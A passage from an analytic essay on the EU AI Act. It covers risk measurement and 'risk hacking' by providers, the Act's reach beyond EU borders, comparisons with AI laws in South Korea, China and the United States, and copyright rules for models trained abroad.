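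Under this model, a program that ranks job applicants could receive a lower risk rating at a small firm where a manager also interviews all 20 applicants than on a national job site, while the draft would treat both uses alike.

The co-authors apply their risk-assessment model to a large language model built for dialogue, such as ChatGPT. The hazards are its opacity, the size of its data set and the poor quality of some of the data, which together can produce discrimination. Copyright and privacy are at risk, and the assessor must weigh them against benefits such as public safety. Ethnicity, gender, age, wealth and education affect how vulnerable people are to bias and misinformation. Possible responses include data standards, human oversight and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model does not reveal personal details from its training data. The assessor also considers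 side effects of regulation, such as compliance costs that keep small competitors out of the market.

This checklist is useful, but the example does not weight the factors or place the language model in a risk tier, so it does not show that two assessors would reach the same answer.

The co-authors themselves raise the objection that their model could be costly. Broad categories are crude but easier to administer than detailed scenarios, which could deter companies from using AI. They reply that the EU could name the main risk factors for each field, software could do part of the assessment, and a few companies with less risky systems could go first. They expect better-fitting rules to save more in the long run than the assessments cost, but they offer no figures. Naming the factors field by field would also bring back some of the standardisation that the model was meant to replace.

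### Measuring risks to rights

The final Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show how much this definition leaves unspecified.

The estimated probability of harm depends on what a company counts. Suppose a hiring program has a 0.01% chance of rejecting any given applicant because of ethnic origin. Over 50,000 applications, if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one such rejection is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. The company could truthfully report either figure. It could also decline to collect data on ethnic origin, observe no discrimination and estimate the probability as zero.

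Severity is even harder to measure, because many rights have no price. Courts sometimes set one. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully sent abroad. Gasiola and colleagues prefer to rank harms by severity, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another.

The obvious way to combine probability and severity, multiplying them for each possible harm and adding up the results, can make a catastrophic but unlikely harm look minor. A harm of severity 1,000 with a probability of 0.1% scores 1, the same as a harm of severity 2 with a probability of 50%. The method also requires actual quantities, which a ranking of harms does not supply.

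Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead puts severity first. The ban on live facial recognition by police applies regardless of how likely harm is in a given case, and Annex III lists uses where the harm could be severe. Probability matters mainly afterwards, when a company claims that its own system poses little risk. They add that the legislature also considered a system's purpose and the burden of regulation, which is why the Act allows emotion recognition for medical reasons. This is a plausible account of how the legislature sorted AI systems, but it is much less help to a company calculating the risk of its own product.

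The paper's main warning is about "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever way of measuring risk puts their system in a lower tier. Article 6(3) gives them an opportunity to do this. It exempts a system listed in Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider is the first to judge whether it does. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result, or prepare for an assessment.

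These conditions concern what a system does, which limits the statistical tricks that Gasiola and colleagues describe. Companies are more likely to argue about words, for example by calling their ranking software "preparatory" because a recruiter makes the final choice. This argument should fail for most hiring software, because Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. A program that only converts CVs to a common format has a better claim to the exemption. The danger that companies will choose a convenient probability is greater in risk management, where they judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

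A provider that uses the exemption must record its reasons and register the system in the EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in 2025, but the EU kept it in a simpler form and confirmed that authorities may ask for the reasons. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. How well these checks work will depend on how many entries authorities review.

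Official guidance has not settled the matter. The European Commission was due to explain the classification rules by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with practical examples, on 19 May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even that version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and disputes over the high-risk duties are unlikely to reach it before those duties begin to apply.

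## Applying EU rules beyond EU borders

Lawyers usually call a law "extraterritorial" when it governs conduct outside the territory of whoever passed it. Floridi notes that the draft Act is extraterritorial only in a narrower sense, because it takes account of conduct abroad that has some connection with EU territory. The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this "territorial extension". Floridi prefers to call the Act "aterritorial", because he thinks it assumes a "post-Westphalian" world. The treaties of Westphalia of 1648 conventionally mark the start of an order in which each state makes the law for its own territory, and Floridi holds that law and territory are no longer automatically linked. In his reading, the Act applies when a system such as a loan-management program "has an impact on European citizens", regardless of where the company that provides or uses it is located.

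The draft's scope article does not quite fit this description. The Commission's text, printed beside Italy's comments in the Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to users located in the EU. It also applies to providers and users in other countries if the system's output "is used in the Union". Citizenship doesn't matter, so the draft applies if a Milan bank's software refuses a loan to a Brazilian who lives in Milan, but not if a Boston bank's software refuses one to an Italian who lives in Boston.

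The user's location matters too, contrary to what Floridi writes. A Dutch lender that scored borrowers in Kenya would fall under the draft even if nobody in Europe felt the effects. The draft probably would not cover a US firm's software that rejected someone applying from Lisbon for remote work, because the firm would use that output in the United States.

The rule on output is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by running AI systems abroad. In recital 11, the European Commission describes an EU company that sends data to a contractor abroad, which runs a high-risk system there and sends back only the results. Without the rule, the law would not cover the system because it never entered the EU market. The final Act keeps all three connections and, as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2* page shows, adds "affected persons that are located in the Union". Scott's term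 is therefore more accurate than Floridi's. Whether the law applies still depends on territory, though a company cannot avoid it simply by basing itself elsewhere.

### Why foreign companies would comply

Floridi expects foreign companies to obey because the EU is a market of 450 million people and accounts for about a sixth of the world economy. He also mentions the fines, whose upper limits range from €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover to €30 million or 6%, whichever is higher. A foreign company that doesn't comply must either leave and lose a large market, or sell illegally and risk a fine. The highest fine would be €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €30 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. That risk might persuade a small firm with few European customers to leave.

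Floridi then cites the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules through markets. Companies that must follow EU rules in Europe also follow them elsewhere, because one standard is more practical than several. Floridi adds that these companies will find it harder to explain why they accept lower standards in other countries.

Under Bradford's theory, EU rules spread abroad only if making a separate version for Europe is impractical or too expensive, a condition Floridi mentions only indirectly. Whether AI meets this condition depends on the product. A developer trains a large model once, at great cost, so the same safety tests and records can serve every market. A company that sells hiring software can more easily test for bias only in the European version, or switch off a feature there. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for the rules on general-purpose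 models, which were not in the draft, than for most of the draft's high-risk rules.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta declined, as PPC Land reported. Meta had already treated Europe separately in 2024, when its Llama 3.2 licence excluded people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that can read images. Refusing the code does not exempt Meta from the Act, and the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

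The legislature raised the highest fine for prohibited practices to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but it lowered the maximum for breaches of the data requirements from the draft's 6% of turnover to 3%. The law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out that the draft's 6% was more than the GDPR allows.

### Sovereignty and a digital constitution

Floridi treats the law's reach as part of "digital sovereignty", meaning legitimate control over data, software, standards and infrastructure. Few of the largest technology companies are European, so the EU exercises much of this control by setting conditions for access to its market.

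Floridi connects this with "digital constitutionalism". Constitutions protect rights and limit state power, and scholars such as Edoardo Celeste and Giovanni De Gregorio extend this idea to digital technology, where private companies also hold power over people. Floridi describes the EU's laws as a "legislative square" of the GDPR, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act on dominant ones. Adding the Data Governance Act makes it a pentagon, and adding the European Health Data Space makes it a hexagram. Together they would govern what he calls the "infosphere", the environment of information in which people now live and work. The EU had adopted all six by early 2025.

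The comparison with a constitution fits the purpose of these laws, which protect fundamental rights against companies as well as states, but it fits their legal status less well. Constitutions are usually hard to change, whereas the EU amended the AI Act by ordinary legislation less than eight months after the Commission proposed the amendment. The Act also exempts AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where one would normally expect a constitution to restrain them.

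### Other countries

Floridi wrote that the EU "is not simply ahead; it has no competition" in governing digital technology. He predicted that China might take inspiration from the draft Act, that the United States would probably prefer antitrust law, and that individual US states might follow the EU, as California had done on privacy. He also expected the draft to have a "harmonising" effect on countries such as Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

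South Korea's AI Basic Act is the best evidence for Floridi's view. In force since January 2026, it imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and recruitment. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is closer to Floridi's test of effects than the EU act's own article on scope is. The Korean fines are much smaller than the EU's, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. Vietnam has also passed an AI law that sorts systems by risk.

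Other countries on Floridi's list chose differently. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties, and the United Kingdom has no general AI law.

China has mostly regulated one technology at a time, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. The generative AI rules require training data from lawful sources, an aim they share with EU law, but they also require content to uphold "core socialist values". It is hard to show that the EU draft influenced these rules. Floridi wrote only that China "may" take inspiration from the EU while following its own approach, so almost any outcome would fit his prediction.

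Floridi's claim that the EU had no competition was reasonable in 2021, when no other major economy had proposed so broad an AI law. But South Korea's duties on high-impact AI began to apply almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties will. The EU also faces competition from a different philosophy. *How Ethics Diverges between American and European AI* (Brusseau, 2025) contrasts the European wish to guarantee safety before technology advances with an American view that more and faster innovation is the best remedy for its risks.

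### The United States

Floridi supports his antitrust prediction partly with a blog post by the US Federal Trade Commission, but the post is about deceptive claims and discrimination rather than monopolies. Antitrust law has since affected AI to some extent. In September 2025, a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised online search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app.

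US federal policy on AI has depended more on presidential orders than on antitrust. In 2023 Floridi called the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI the two most influential initiatives of their kind. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he signed another order, which sought to override state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name.

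Colorado's 2024 law was the clearest American parallel to the EU's approach. It placed duties on companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It also exempted "narrow procedural tasks", a phrase that appears in the final Act. The state postponed the law, then replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the replacement dropped the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination.

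Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Companies will have to tell job applicants, for instance, that they use AI, and give them more information if they are rejected. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) and said he may have been ahead of his time. The new law keeps some of the EU's approach, since applicants still receive information about decisions, but companies no longer have to look for discrimination in advance.

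The retreat matters beyond Colorado because the 2024 law had been central to both state and federal debates, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Texas removed most duties on private users of high-risk AI from its own bill before passing it that June.

California offers better evidence for Floridi. A law it passed in September 2025 requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. These duties resemble the EU's rules on systemic risk. But the legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so state legislators may have reached similar conclusions without following Brussels.

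### The EU's turn towards competitiveness

Floridi expected the EU to lead by example, but it has since become less confident in its own rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The US government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules.

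The European Commission says it proposed amending the Act because of difficulties in applying it, which it had examined through a public consultation, meetings with those affected and a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The title of the resulting regulation describes its purpose as "simplification". The EU had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk duties, since technical standards were missing, and it kept most of those duties and added a ban. This was a partial retreat, but opponents of regulation elsewhere could still cite it.

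Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's delay among the signs of a wider concern about overregulation that led Colorado to change course. EU negotiators agreed on the delay only in May 2026, the month Colorado replaced its law, so their agreement can hardly have caused the change. But the Commission had proposed a delay six months earlier, and that proposal may have had some influence. The EU's example could therefore encourage other governments to pull back from regulation as well as to adopt it.

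### Risky research abroad

Floridi ends by warning that the law may "merely push out of the EU some risky AI R&D". Companies could develop products where rules are weak or unenforced and then sell them in Europe, while the EU checks whether the products currently comply and ignores how they were developed. Elsewhere he calls this export of unethical research "ethics dumping".

His example is a medical device trained on personal data in breach of EU rules. Suppose a company trains software to detect tumours on 200,000 patients' scans that it had no legal right to use. A European authority could stop this in Europe, so the company does it abroad and then applies to sell the finished device in the EU. The assessors find the device accurate, robust and well documented. If they don't also check how it was trained, the company profits from doing something the law forbids its European competitors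 to do.

If an assessor examined only the finished device, the place of training would decide the outcome, although aterritorial law is supposed to make place irrelevant. Floridi concludes that the EU must also respect "atemporality", the principle that it should not matter when someone took an unethical step. The assessor would therefore have to examine the training as well.

Floridi's definition of aterritoriality does not support this conclusion by itself, because it depends on a system's effect on Europeans. If the scans came from patients in India and the device works well, the way it was trained does not harm European patients. The GDPR would not normally cover such training, so the company may not have broken any EU law. To exclude the device, the EU would need the further principle that it should not benefit when foreigners are treated in ways it forbids at home. Floridi points to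 Article 3(5) of the Treaty on European Union, which commits the EU to promoting its values and human rights in the wider world. This supports the principle but does not specify which data a company may use. His case is stronger if the scans came from patients in Europe, whom EU law protects directly.

The AI Act itself gives companies little reason to move their research. Article 2(8) of the final version exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory that moved from Paris to a country with weaker rules would still have to meet the Act's requirements to sell its product in Europe. The GDPR and copyright law give companies a stronger reason to move, since they can restrict the training itself. Most leading AI models already came from the United States and China before the Act, so the fact that they still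 do does not show that regulation drove research away.

### Checking a product's history

In the final Act, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for their training data, covering "the origin of data" and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The draft mentioned only "data collection". According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, openness about the original purpose should make it easier to comply with data protection law. The tumour-detection company would therefore have to account for the origin of its scans, wherever it trained the software. But Article 10 does not expressly prohibit a device trained on unlawfully obtained data.

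The provider must also declare that its system complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, advises that this declaration is not conclusive proof of compliance. An authority that finds that a model was trained unlawfully under the GDPR can fine the company or order it to delete the data or, if proportionate, the model.

How far the original breach affects later use depends on whether the software still contains personal data and who runs it. If it does contain personal data and its developer runs it, authorities must judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes this use unlawful too. A hospital that buys such software and processes the data itself should check where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. If the software is truly anonymous, however, the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training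 should not affect its later operation. The company could still face penalties for the training, but the hospital could go on using the device. Italian law is closer to Floridi's principle, because it forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

The AI Act also conflicts with atemporality, because its duties depend on when a system reached the market. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For AI in medical devices, the duties now begin in August 2028.

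The final Act's boldest attempt to regulate training abroad concerns copyright. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of data mining. Under *Recital 106*, this applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" where training took place. The reasoning, which is close to Floridi's, is that nobody should gain an advantage in Europe from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

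The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* disputes that the recital can achieve this. Recitals cannot create duties by themselves, and copyright law applies country by country. If a company copies a French newspaper's articles onto servers in the United States and trains its model there, US law governs the copying. Selling the finished model in France does not make that copying an infringement of French copyright. EU law might apply if the company collected the articles from servers in Europe.

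Supporters of the recital reply that the duty is a condition of entering the EU market, like a safety rule for imported toys. This is a good defence of requiring a copyright policy, but it does not make past copying abroad unlawful. The blog post favours voluntary commitments through the code of practice. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), which calls the problem around the recital an "extraterritorial gap", reports on a joint letter to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The letter's signatories, however, called for stronger safeguards, warning that AI models were already exploiting protected works.

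Enforcement is limited as well. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, but does not examine the data work by work. The European Commission says models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even after that date, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), their providers need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if this is impossible, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps but can keep selling the model.
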